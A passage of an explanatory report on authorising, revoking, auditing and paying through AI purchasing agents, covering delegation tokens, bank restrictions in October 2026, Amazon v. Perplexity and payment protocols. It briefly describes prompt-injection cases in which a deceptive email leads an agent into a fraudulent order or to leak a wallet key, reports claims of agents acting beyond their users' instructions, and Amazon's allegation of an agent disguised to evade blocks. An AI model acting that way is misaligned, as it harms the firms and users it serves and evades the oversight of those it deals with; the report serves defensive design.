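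The rule has a gap when one agent delegates to several others. The sourcing agent could give three checkout agents $120 each. Each grant is within the limit, but together the three agents could spend $360. A shared total closes the gap. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment protocol for the identity company ChainIT that keeps such a total in a ledger, which reserves money before it authorises any payment. In the paper's example, two requests for $4,000 each arrive together when an agent has $5,000 left for the month. The ledger handles them one after the other, so one succeeds and the other fails. Without the reservation, both could be checked against the same $5,000 balance and go through.

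Sweeney (2026) writes in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that OAuth's existing method for exchanging one token for another can record a chain of agents but doesn't enforce the narrowing rule. Sweeney also cites a flaw, disclosed in February 2026, that lets a compromised agent in the middle of a chain combine tokens from two separate delegations. The server will then sign a new token for a chain that never existed, so a shop that checked the signature would find nothing wrong.

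Sweeney would route every link through a central server, which checks that each grant is narrower than the last and signs a receipt for it. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) instead lets an agent derive an equal or narrower token by itself, and anyone with the original issuer's public key can verify the whole chain offline. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) has the same aim. Offline checking works even when a server is down, but a shop that contacts nobody cannot learn that the firm has withdrawn its permission. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) therefore bases the check on both the chain of grants and recent revocation information.

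IDPro's *Assembly Required* argues that the existing standards already work and that the missing part is an agreed way to combine them. Sweeney's proposal is closer to this view than it looks, because it also combines existing standards and defines no new token format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has so far chosen to combine existing standards. By September 2026 one of its working groups had adopted Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), which applies them to agents, and was continuing it under the name AIMS. It is still a draft, and according to Sweeney it leaves the details of delegation to OAuth. The proposals from Sweeney, Niyikiza and Asor are individual drafts.

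### Misuse within the permitted limits

Suppose a thief poses as a colleague at a new branch office and emails the purchasing agent to ask for $480 of toner, planning to resell it. The agent orders the toner from an approved shop, within its budget, using a valid token. Every check passes, because the agent has permission to make the purchase and the thief has only given it a reason to do so.

Narrow permissions still limit the damage. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), which the identity company SpruceID submitted to NIST, treats some successful prompt injections as inevitable and relies on these limits to contain them. If the firm's rule also lists permitted delivery addresses, the branch-office order fails. A thief who sells overpriced cartridges through an approved marketplace could still persuade the agent to buy them.

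The firm could require a person to approve unusual orders, such as anything over $200 or going to a new address. For this to work, the order she approves has to be the one that goes through. Blackburn and colleagues have the payment system compute a hash, which they call a digest, from the details of the transaction:

*d* = Hash(payer, payee, destination, amount, currency, invoice, expiry, …)

The approver signs off on *d*. Just before sending the payment, the system recomputes the digest from the actual instruction. If someone has changed the supplier's bank account since the approval, the two values differ and the system stops the payment.

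The protocol also separates duties, so the agent can propose a payment but cannot complete it alone. The agent never has unrestricted access to the bank login or the wallet's keys. Separate software checks the agent's identity, the delegation, information about the payee, the available budget and any approvals, and any failure stops the payment. If every check passes, the software issues a single-use credential for that transaction, which expires within minutes.

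In the paper's main example, a company's finance director lets a procurement agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice without involving anyone. When it proposes paying a new vendor $50,000, the director and a second authorised person must both approve the same digest. Their approval covers only that payment and does not change the agent's limits.

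ChainIT has a commercial interest in the protocol, and Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of it. They say it cannot prevent a fraudster from deceiving an authorised person about what an invoice is for, and that an attacker who takes over a legitimate agent may be able to use its key. The toner thief needs only the agent's authority, so the approval threshold matters more than the cryptography for a $480 order.

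Approval also takes time and attention. An order that needs the manager's consent waits until she is back at her desk, which removes much of the benefit of an agent that works at any hour. If she sees dozens of routine requests, she may start approving them without reading them. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue", though they do not measure how often it happens. With a higher threshold, she gets fewer requests and has more reason to read each one, but any fraudulent order below it goes through without a human seeing it.

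SpruceID objects to requiring a new OAuth approval for each interaction. It would instead give agents permissions for specific purposes in advance and have them ask only when they need more. The request should make sense to someone who hasn't followed the task, so that a person can review it later. SpruceID would also let a second agent approve requests if a human has authorised it to. This would save time, but a deceptive email that fooled the first agent might also fool the second.

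### Managing the account inside the firm

SpruceID recommends giving an agent a lasting identity, so that the firm can trace its actions, and separate, short-lived permissions that cover a particular task or session. The purchasing agent might keep its name and mailbox for years but need its permission to order supplies renewed every month.

In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's directory service that manages agents' accounts, an agent has a sponsor, a person or group responsible for deciding whether the firm still needs it and what it should have access to. A separate owner can handle the technical side. Administrators can bundle permissions into packages with an end date. As that date approaches, the system notifies the sponsor, and the access lapses unless someone renews it. Microsoft's tools can also alert the sponsor's manager and any co-sponsors when the sponsor changes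 jobs or leaves.

Unlike an alert, which somebody has to act on, the end date protects the firm even if everyone forgets about the agent. Suppose the office manager, who sponsors the purchasing agent, resigns. By her last day the firm should either appoint a new sponsor, who reviews what the agent can reach, or close the agent's account. To close it, the firm has to disable the login, cancel the agent's permissions at each shop, recover any money in its wallet and destroy its private key. Someone should read the agent's mailbox for a few months, since invoices and renewal notices will keep arriving.

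### How long revocation takes

Suppose the agent's token is valid from 10:00 to 11:00, and the manager discovers the fake branch-office order at 10:10 and revokes the agent's permission. A shop that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting orders until 11:00, because revoking the permission does not change the token the agent already has. McGuinness therefore treats a short token lifetime as the main control. Sweeney would cap tokens at one hour and recommends fifteen minutes, which would end the agent's access at 10:15.

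Short-lived access tokens achieve little if the agent can keep getting new ones. OAuth systems often also issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that software can exchange for new access tokens while the user is away, so the manager has to cancel that too. Sweeney would keep such credentials in a vault on the central server, which makes requests on the agent's behalf and returns only the results. An attacker who compromised the agent would then find no lasting credential to steal, but one who took over the central server could reach many people's accounts.

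Alternatively, the shop can ask the authorisation server before every order whether the permission is still valid. Revocation then takes effect as soon as the server records it, but each order takes slightly longer, and the shop has to turn the agent away if the server is down. To reduce these costs the shop can store a recent answer. Under Blackburn and colleagues' protocol, it may rely on a stored answer only if

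current time − time of the answer ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the authority policy)

If the lower limit is five minutes, an order could go through almost five minutes after the manager revoked the permission. The protocol requires a live check for riskier payments, such as those that are irreversible or go to a new payee.

**Agents further down the chain.** The purchasing agent may have delegated part of its authority before the manager acted. If the sourcing agent obtained a one-hour token at 10:09, that token could work until 11:09, even though the original expires at 11:00. Each further link can add to the delay, so if every agent exchanges its token just before it expires and receives a fresh hour, three agents in a chain could keep working for almost three hours. Niyikiza's design avoids this by ensuring that no new token can outlast the one it came from.

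McGuinness warns that revoking a permission anywhere in a chain cannot cancel tokens that servers have already issued further down, and recommends short token lifetimes and live checks at sensitive services. Sweeney wants revocation to cancel at once every token derived from the original. The central server makes that feasible, but only for requests that pass through it.

Even then, the sourcing agent's program may be running on another company's computers. Revocation makes its next request fail, but it doesn't stop the program or delete the stock records it has already copied. The firm has to ask that company to do both.

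**Commitments already made.** Revoking the agent's permission at 10:10 does not cancel an order it placed at 10:05. The firm has to contact the shop, stop the delivery if there is time, and cancel any subscription the agent has started. The firm may not know whether a payment went through, for example if the connection failed just after the agent sent it. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to check the payment's status with the payment service before retrying, because otherwise it could pay twice.

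### What an outsider needs from the log

The toner shop, an insurer or a court may later want to know how $480 of toner came to be delivered to a thief. They would need more than a log line reading "purchasing agent: order placed". The record should identify the firm the agent was acting for, the version of the agent that placed the order, and any other agents involved. It should also include the agent's permission at the time, the exact order, the name of anyone who approved it and what that person saw, and when the shop had last checked for revocation. Later events, such as a refund or the revocation itself, belong in the same record.

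Blackburn and colleagues' system never edits an old entry. If the firm lowers the agent's limit from $500 to $300, the system adds a new entry linked to the old one, so a reviewer can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do on any past date. An outsider also needs some assurance that the firm hasn't rewritten its log. Signed entries help, and so does comparing the firm's log with the shop's, using the token number that both should contain.

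Chains of agents are harder to verify. In McGuinness's main design, only the signature on the final token protects the names of the earlier agents, so an outsider has to trust whoever issued that token. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (2026) adds a signed receipt for each link, identifying the server that added the agent. The draft is experimental, and Sweeney notes that no standard yet defines an audit trail that organisations can pass to one another.

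The firm also has to keep the email from the supposed branch office, because even a complete record of permissions would not explain why the agent placed the order. Without the email, nobody could tell whether a thief had deceived the agent or the agent had made the mistake by itself. If the agent's log included a hash of the email, made when the agent read it, an investigator could check that the firm had not altered the message afterwards.

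## Whether banks and websites let agents in

A bank or shop can refuse to deal with a firm's purchasing agent, even if the firm has given the agent a narrow permission and keeps a complete log of how the agent uses it. Suppose the office manager wants the agent to check the firm's bank account every evening and pay any invoices that are due. The bank has no login for agents, so she gives the agent her own username and password without the bank's agreement. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, that most banks' rules require people to log in to their accounts themselves.

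The bank can block the agent or let it log in as the manager. If the agent logs in with her password and the one-time code from her phone, the bank cannot tell from the session that an agent was involved, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). The article announces a product from Descope, which sells a separate sign-in for agents as a third option.

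Banks already let customers give human helpers access to their accounts. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer can appoint a delegate, such as a bookkeeper, who gets a separate username and password. The customer can limit some delegates to viewing the account. The agreement also covers business accounts, but it describes these representatives as people, so a manager could not appoint an AI purchasing agent.

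### What the banks did in October 2026

The dispute grew after Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, which Amazon blocked in September. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. He named Muse and another agent, Instinct. Charles Schwab and Citigroup described similar blocks that week, while Wells Fargo changed its terms instead. A legal update in National Law Review compares the four companies.

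| Firm | Outside agents that log in as the customer | What agents may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them (13 October) | Read data such as balances through open banking providers; no transfers or bill payments |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them (14 October) | Read data through approved connections; Schwab is developing new ones for AI tools that cannot move money |
| Citigroup | Does not permit them (16 October) | Read limited data through certain open banking providers |
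| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November | Read data through approved connections, or use the customer's login |

Even Wells Fargo's permission is conditional. In a notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, the bank reserves the right to restrict or block certain AI tools.

Open banking lets a customer authorise a company such as Plaid to fetch information from the bank. An agent with this access could check whether a refund had arrived, but a person would still have to pay the invoices. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. As IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains, the permissions that Schwab sets would make the connection read-only. MCP does not do this itself.

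Bank of America is also restricting agents. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure a human authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) puts Schwab's client assets at $13.3 trillion, so that is a tiny number for a company of its size. Wurster takes the low number as a sign that people are not ready to trust AI with their full accounts. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, so the number doesn't show how many get in by passing as customers.

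Later changes have mostly been about liability. From 1 January 2027, a new Chase agreement will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Citi, like Wells Fargo, now makes customers responsible for their agents' mistakes.

### Did agents exceed their instructions?

On 22 October Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that banks had detected unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Some agents appeared to be acting independently of their users' instructions, and some had reportedly contacted call centres. The banks' on-the-record statements were milder. A Chase spokesperson said customers should not give anyone their usernames and passwords. Morgan Stanley, which Mills's sources said had begun blocking agents, said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms."

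Two people then confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, according to Gulf News, but the claim that agents exceeded their instructions still comes from Axios's unnamed sources. Neither report identifies a customer who lost money.

Banks also cannot easily tell whether an agent has disobeyed its user, because they can see a transfer but not the customer's instructions to the agent. One executive told Mills that their bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorised an agent at all. In many cases customers had handed over their login details, Mills told CBS News for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The evidence that agents enter accounts without the bank's approval is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they disobey their users.

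### Passwords, liability and cheap deposits

The security argument for blocking agents applies even to those that follow instructions. Sharing a password gives an agent all of the manager's access and weakens the bank's other checks. One-time codes, for example, are meant to stop someone who has only the password, but they don't help if the customer shares them too. Criminals can also build fake agents to collect logins, or use prompt injection to change a genuine agent's payment instructions. The bank may find it hard to tell the manager's agent from a thief's program using a stolen password.

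Executives also worry about who would pay for a mistake. Wurster said of such agents, "We can't control it, the client can't control it," and asked who would be liable if something went wrong, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. Dimon warned customers that giving an agent access involves a "liability transfer".

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that agents could continually compare interest rates and move customers' spare cash to whichever account pays more. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. Banks use the cheap deposits in checking accounts to fund loans, and Sløk warns of an "agentic bank run" if many customers' agents move that money elsewhere.

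One estimate in National Law Review puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. The consultancy McKinsey forecast in October 2025 that agents could cut global bank profits by up to $170 billion by 2027 if banks failed to adapt, according to OECD's *McKinsey Warns Agentic AI Could Cut Global Bank Profits by $170 Billion* (2025). Both figures are projections, not measurements of money that agents have moved.

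Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, calls the idea "completely overdone" because customers can already go online and move their money to a better rate. But Sløk's argument is about customers who never get round to doing that, and an agent would do it for them.

Blocking agents protects both customers' passwords and banks' deposits, so the blocks don't show which reason matters more. What banks do once agents can identify themselves securely would be more revealing. If banks were worried only about impersonation, they could let an identified agent with a spending limit move money to a competitor. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that, for now, JPMorgan is building its own cash-moving service, Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing its own assistant, Charley. Banks can control in-house tools more easily and use them to influence where the money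 goes.

### The case for letting agents in

The technology investor David Sacks responded to the Axios report by defending agents that act at their users' direction. He accepts that sharing a password may violate a bank's terms, but says these cases "are in no way cyberattacks." He wants banks to follow American Express, which lets Muse users connect through an authorised link and limit or withdraw the agent's access. He also thinks read-only access is a sensible interim step and wants banks to be careful about full access through a customer's password. He and the banks therefore mostly agree about passwords, but differ over how quickly banks should offer agents a better way to connect.

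Letting independent agents in could also increase competition between banks. National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?* discusses a forthcoming article on autonomous shopping agents by the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher. An agent could compare thousands of financial products in seconds and complete a switch that the customer would otherwise find too much trouble. If each bank admits only its own assistant, customers may get help within each bank but lose an independent agent that can move them between banks.

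However, if banks let agents in, the company that controls the agent could become the new gatekeeper. It could decide which accounts the customer sees, and it might steer the customer towards a bank that pays it. Bartholomew suggests independent audits and protections against such self-dealing.

### An unfinished open banking rule

The United States has been trying to settle a similar dispute since before these agents existed. Budgeting apps used to log in with customers' passwords and copy the information on the screen, which is called screen scraping. JPMorgan fought with data companies such as Plaid over this practice.

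Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement this right, which would require banks to share account data with consumers and their "authorized third parties" through dedicated interfaces, free of charge. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

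The CFPB began reconsidering the rule in August 2025 and sent a new proposal to the White House for review a year later. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on fees. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees the CFPB allowed. National Law Review's update, written after the October restrictions, still describes the rule as unsettled. The CFPB also has to decide who counts as a consumer's authorised representative, which could determine whether an agent qualifies.

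If agents qualify, a bank could give each one a delegated token instead of letting it log in with the customer's password, which would resolve much of the dispute over impersonation.

The 2024 rule would not resolve the dispute over moving money, because it requires banks to share data, not to carry out an agent's transfers. An agent could find that a customer's savings earn 0.1% and recommend a better account, but the customer might still have to make the switch. A high access fee could keep agents out as effectively as a block. Because the rule concerns consumers' data, it would not give the small firm a right to connect its purchasing agent to a business account.

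### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading US case on these questions is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' private accounts and ignoring repeated requests to stop. According to Amazon, the companies had agreed to pause shopping by agents in 2024, but Perplexity later resumed it and disguised Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports these claims.

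Perplexity said Amazon wanted to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Like the banks that stand to lose deposits, Amazon objects to agents for security reasons but also stands to lose money from them.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. To win under that law, Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, and that this caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

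The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because Comet's agent needs a user's direction, which meant that the users had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

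Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling concerned only the temporary ban, so Amazon can still pursue its claims in the lower court.

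Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an agent's provider may be protected from a hacking claim if the user directed the agent. Someone who tells Comet to buy a toner cartridge has clearly done so. The purchasing agent works from a standing instruction, and nobody tells it to log in each time. A court might treat that instruction as direction too, but this is less certain. An agent that did something its user had not asked for would be an even harder case.

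The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. It is a preliminary decision about computer-access law, so Rijo (2026) overstates it in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by describing agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". A website can still use technical blocks, as Amazon does against Muse. A bank's terms can likewise forbid customers to share passwords, even if a court would not treat the resulting login as hacking. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial services lawyers expect the use of agents to test consumer protection law as well.

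### Agents that announce themselves

Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, want agents to identify themselves openly. They published a first draft of their Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined as design partners.

Suppose a customer asks Muse to change an order from an online shop. Muse first checks the shop's website to find out what the shop offers to agents and how to connect. It can begin as a guest, which may be enough to ask about the returns policy. Before Muse can change the order, the customer must sign in on the shop's page, unless they have already set up credentials with Muse. The customer also chooses whether Muse can make changes to the account or only view it. The shop then opens a session tied to Muse's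 cryptographic key and decides whether Muse should use the shop's web pages, a software interface or the shop's own agent.

The planned additions include more precise limits on particular actions and a way for agents to pay without sharing card details, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. Descope's product already combines Poppy with approval by phone. For example, an agent that finds a flight overnight can hold the fare and send the customer the airline, times and total price to approve in the morning.

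Poppy would solve much of the problem of agents posing as customers, but it doesn't require businesses to accept agents. An agent that identifies itself is also easy to block. PYMNTS found that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic. At the other 77%, a disguised agent may get in unnoticed, while one that identifies itself depends on the merchant's policy. If Amazon's account is right, Comet regained access to Amazon's store by disguising itself after Amazon had objected to it.

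Agents will have a reason to identify themselves only if businesses treat them better for doing so, or get better at catching the ones that don't. Large companies have little need to offer better treatment. When Dimon said JPMorgan would keep outside agents out, he named Muse and Instinct, even though Meta makes Muse and Instinct is one of Poppy's partners. Descope argues in Help Net Security's article that smaller businesses have more need to, because customers who shop through agents can go to a competitor that accepts agents. Descope has an interest in saying so, but a toner shop probably does need the purchasing agent's orders more than JPMorgan needs the agent's deposits.

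## Wallets and payments: who can move the money

If a firm's purchasing agent pays a toner shop by card, the firm's bank can refuse the payment or cancel the card. A stablecoin payment needs only the wallet's private key, and the blockchain does not check whether the agent, the firm or a thief is using it. A firm that gives its agent a stablecoin wallet therefore has to decide who controls the key.

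### Who controls the key

The simplest arrangement is to store the key in a file that the agent's program can read. The agent can then pay without asking anyone, but so can anybody who copies the file, and a prompt injection might cause the agent to send the key to a stranger. The firm cannot cancel a stolen key as it would a card, so it can only try to move the remaining coins to a new wallet before the thief takes them. The issuer of a stablecoin such as USDC can freeze the coins at an address, but by then the thief may have exchanged them for another asset.

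The firm can instead keep the key in separate software that decides whether to sign, as Blackburn and colleagues do. The choice of who runs that software determines who can stop a payment and how much a thief can take.

| Who controls the key | Who can spend | Who can freeze or recover the money | What a stolen key costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent and anyone who copies the key | Nobody at the firm can freeze it; recovery needs a backup copy | The whole balance |
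| The operator, such as an IT contractor | The contractor's software and staff | The contractor can stop signing payments | The whole balance |
| A wallet company | The company, at the agent's request | The company can freeze payments and restore a lost login | With a stolen login, whatever the company's limits allow; with the company's own key, the whole balance |
| Three parties, any two of whom must sign | Any two together | Any two can move the money to a new wallet | Nothing, unless the thief gets a second key |
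| A smart contract | Whoever its rules allow | The owner can remove the agent's key | With the agent's key, what is left of its limit; with the owner's key, usually everything |

A firm that loses access to its wallet can regain it most easily if a wallet company runs the wallet, because the company can check the firm's identity and issue a new login. But the company can also freeze the wallet against the firm's wishes, and the firm may lose its money if the company fails.

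Splitting control of a wallet among keys held by the agent's server, a wallet company and the firm, which keeps its key in a safe, protects the money if one key is stolen or lost. The server and the company sign routine payments together, and the firm uses its key only in an emergency. But the company has to check payments before signing them. If it signs whatever the server sends, a thief who takes over the server can spend as freely as if the server held the only key.

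A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it under fixed rules. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes three ways to use one to control an agent's payments. A contract can let the agent call only certain functions. The stablecoin's contract can give the agent an allowance, permission to move up to a set amount from the firm's balance. Or the wallet itself can be a contract that checks each payment against rules about totals, timing and context.

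A $500 allowance limits the agent's total spending because it shrinks with each purchase, but it doesn't restrict the agent to buying toner, and someone has to renew it each month. A contract wallet can restrict purchases and renew the allowance automatically if its programmer foresees the need. But the program may contain mistakes, and someone can fix them only if they can change the contract, which also gives them a good deal of control over the money.

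### How much a spending limit protects

A limit on each payment does little against software that can pay quickly. Suppose the purchasing agent mostly buys small pieces of market data, so the firm caps each payment at $5. At midnight a fault or a thief starts sending 20 payments a minute, and nobody notices until six in the morning:

$5 × 20 payments a minute × 360 minutes = $36,000

All 7,200 payments are within the limit. A cumulative cap of $500 would stop them after 100 payments, which takes five minutes. More generally, the firm's exposure is

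*E* = min(*c* × *r* × *t*, *L*, *B*)

where *c* is the cap per payment, *r* the number of payments a minute, *t* the minutes until somebody stops them, *L* the cumulative cap and *B* the money the wallet can reach. A wallet that contains only $500 therefore gives the same protection as a $500 cap, provided it does not refill itself from the firm's bank account.

The protection weakens if the firm has several wallets. Ten wallets with separate $500 caps allow a loss of $5,000, even if the firm thinks of its budget as $500. The firm needs one total that covers all ten, like the ledger that Blackburn and colleagues use to reserve money before each payment. Monthly caps also reset, so a thief who starts shortly before midnight on 31 October could take $500 from one wallet in October and another $500 in November.

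The cap per payment still helps because it slows the loss. If the agent is losing $100 a minute, an alarm that stops it within two minutes limits the loss to $200. But a thief who takes $20 a month may never trigger an alarm or reach a cap, so somebody has to compare payments with what the firm received to find the theft.

### Paying by card: ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works inside dots, OpenAI's personal agent, and is available only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible cards. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describe how a purchase works.

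1. The user adds a card once, through a secure form and not in the chat. The bank may ask for a one-time verification.
2. The agent finds the product and prepares the order on the shop's website.
3. The user sees the shop, the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The wallet records what the user approved.
4. The card network issues a token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
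5. The agent pays with the token at the shop's ordinary checkout. The bank and the network decide whether to accept the payment, and the charge goes to the real card.
6. The shop confirms the order. Until then the user can't be sure that there is one, because approving the payment does not place the order, as CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) points out.

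A token stands in for the card number, so the agent and the shop never see the real one. According to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*, each token works only once, so a thief who steals one cannot keep using the card.

OpenAI expects users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on price, category or time. Business Today describes such limits as already available, but The Paypers and ENSafrica describe them as plans. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for each purchase "a faster checkout button" and expects such approvals to disappear.

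Shops may also turn the agent away by accident. Many have tuned their systems to stop automated checkouts, and Help Net Security reports that fraud software may decline a legitimate purchase. OpenAI asks shops to recognise requests signed with Web Bot Auth and is working with fraud-detection companies and payment processors.

Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, which began in 2025, sets out how agents can take part in card payments. Mastercard is now testing a score in the United States that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a transaction, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay*. An agent booking a trip might buy flights, a hotel and a train ticket from several companies within minutes, which looks much like a thief using a stolen card. The score is meant to help banks approve such purchases, but it doesn't estimate whether the agent is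 doing what its user asked, which a bank also needs to know.

### Paying inside a web request: x402

The designers of the web reserved a status code, 402, for "Payment Required", but websites hardly used it. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed the x402 protocol, which uses the code to let programs pay for data and online services. For example, the purchasing agent could pay a data service for information on the wholesale price of a toner cartridge, even if the firm has no account there.

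1. The agent requests the price, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server replies with code 402, the amount (say $0.01), the stablecoin it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software checks the amount against its limits and signs an authorisation to transfer $0.01 to that address. The authorisation contains an expiry time and a number that works only once.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
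5. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks it and submits it to the blockchain. The facilitator pays the network's transaction fee.
6. The stablecoin's contract checks the signature, marks the number as used and moves the money.
7. The server sends the price.

The facilitator cannot raise the amount or change the recipient, because the signature covers both. But the server can still take the payment and send nothing in step 7. If it sends the data before the transfer is complete, it risks not being paid, since the wallet may turn out to be empty.

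In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the use of x402 on Base, a blockchain launched by Coinbase. They estimate that 136.7 million payments cost about $355,583 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Card fees usually include a fixed charge of several cents, so a one-cent card payment would cost the seller more than it brought in.

| | ChatGPT Wallet | x402 |
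|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user approves each purchase | Software can sign within limits the owner has set |
| Reversal | The bank can reverse a charge after a successful dispute | The transfer is final; the seller can choose to send a refund |
| Fees | The shop pays its usual card fees; OpenAI adds none at launch | About $0.0026 a payment on Base, which the facilitator pays |
| Identity | The bank knows the cardholder, and the user passes a security check | The seller needs only a wallet address and a valid signature |
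| Disputes | Card protections cover eligible disputes, such as defective goods | The protocol has no dispute procedure |

The right to dispute a charge is probably worth more to the firm than a lower fee on a $30 toner order, but low fees matter more for a thousand one-cent lookups, because hardly anyone would dispute a single one. Even a fee of a quarter of a cent per payment is too much if the service charges a tenth of a cent, so very small payments have to be settled in batches.

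Visa's experimental wallet combines the two approaches, since agents earn stablecoins but the owner must add a Visa card. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo among the competing standards and finds that x402 has by far the most traffic.

### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed mandates that show the toner shop what the firm wanted to buy, which a card token or stablecoin transfer doesn't include. It can work with different payment methods. Google published AP2 in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026.

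AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the purchase from the payment. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy particular items. A Payment Mandate gives the companies handling the money evidence that the agent may pay for those items. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions before the agent has chosen anything, or closed, authorising a specific order.

If the office manager is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs a statement of the items and the price. A screen that no language model controls shows her the order. When she approves it, the software creates a closed mandate of each type, and both contain the same hash:

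*h* = Hash(the checkout signed by the shop)

If someone tries to use the payment for a different basket, the hashes won't match. A company acting as the credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against the order it signed, takes the payment and returns a signed receipt.

If the manager won't be present, she signs open mandates in advance. They might allow the agent to buy printer supplies from shops A and B, for up to $120, until 16 October. They also include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. Two days later, the agent finds a cartridge and signs the closed mandates itself.

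| Document | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout: the items and price | The shop | The shop again, when the mandate comes back |
| Open mandates: the conditions | The user, or an agent provider that the others trust | The shop checks conditions on the purchase; payment companies check conditions on the payment |
| Closed mandates: this order and this amount | The user or a trusted agent provider if the user is present; otherwise the agent | The shop and the payment companies |
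| Receipts | The shop and its payment processor | Anyone settling a dispute |

The agent must show each party only the conditions that party needs to see. The shop can check that the firm wants printer supplies without seeing conditions that concern only the payment. If it saw the firm's spending limit, it might raise its price to match.

When an agent provider signs for the user, the shop relies on the provider's word that the user approved. AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep the documents, how they settle disputes or how one agent can pass a mandate to another. The signed records could help decide who bears a loss, but AP2 sets no rule for that.

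### What the signatures cannot show

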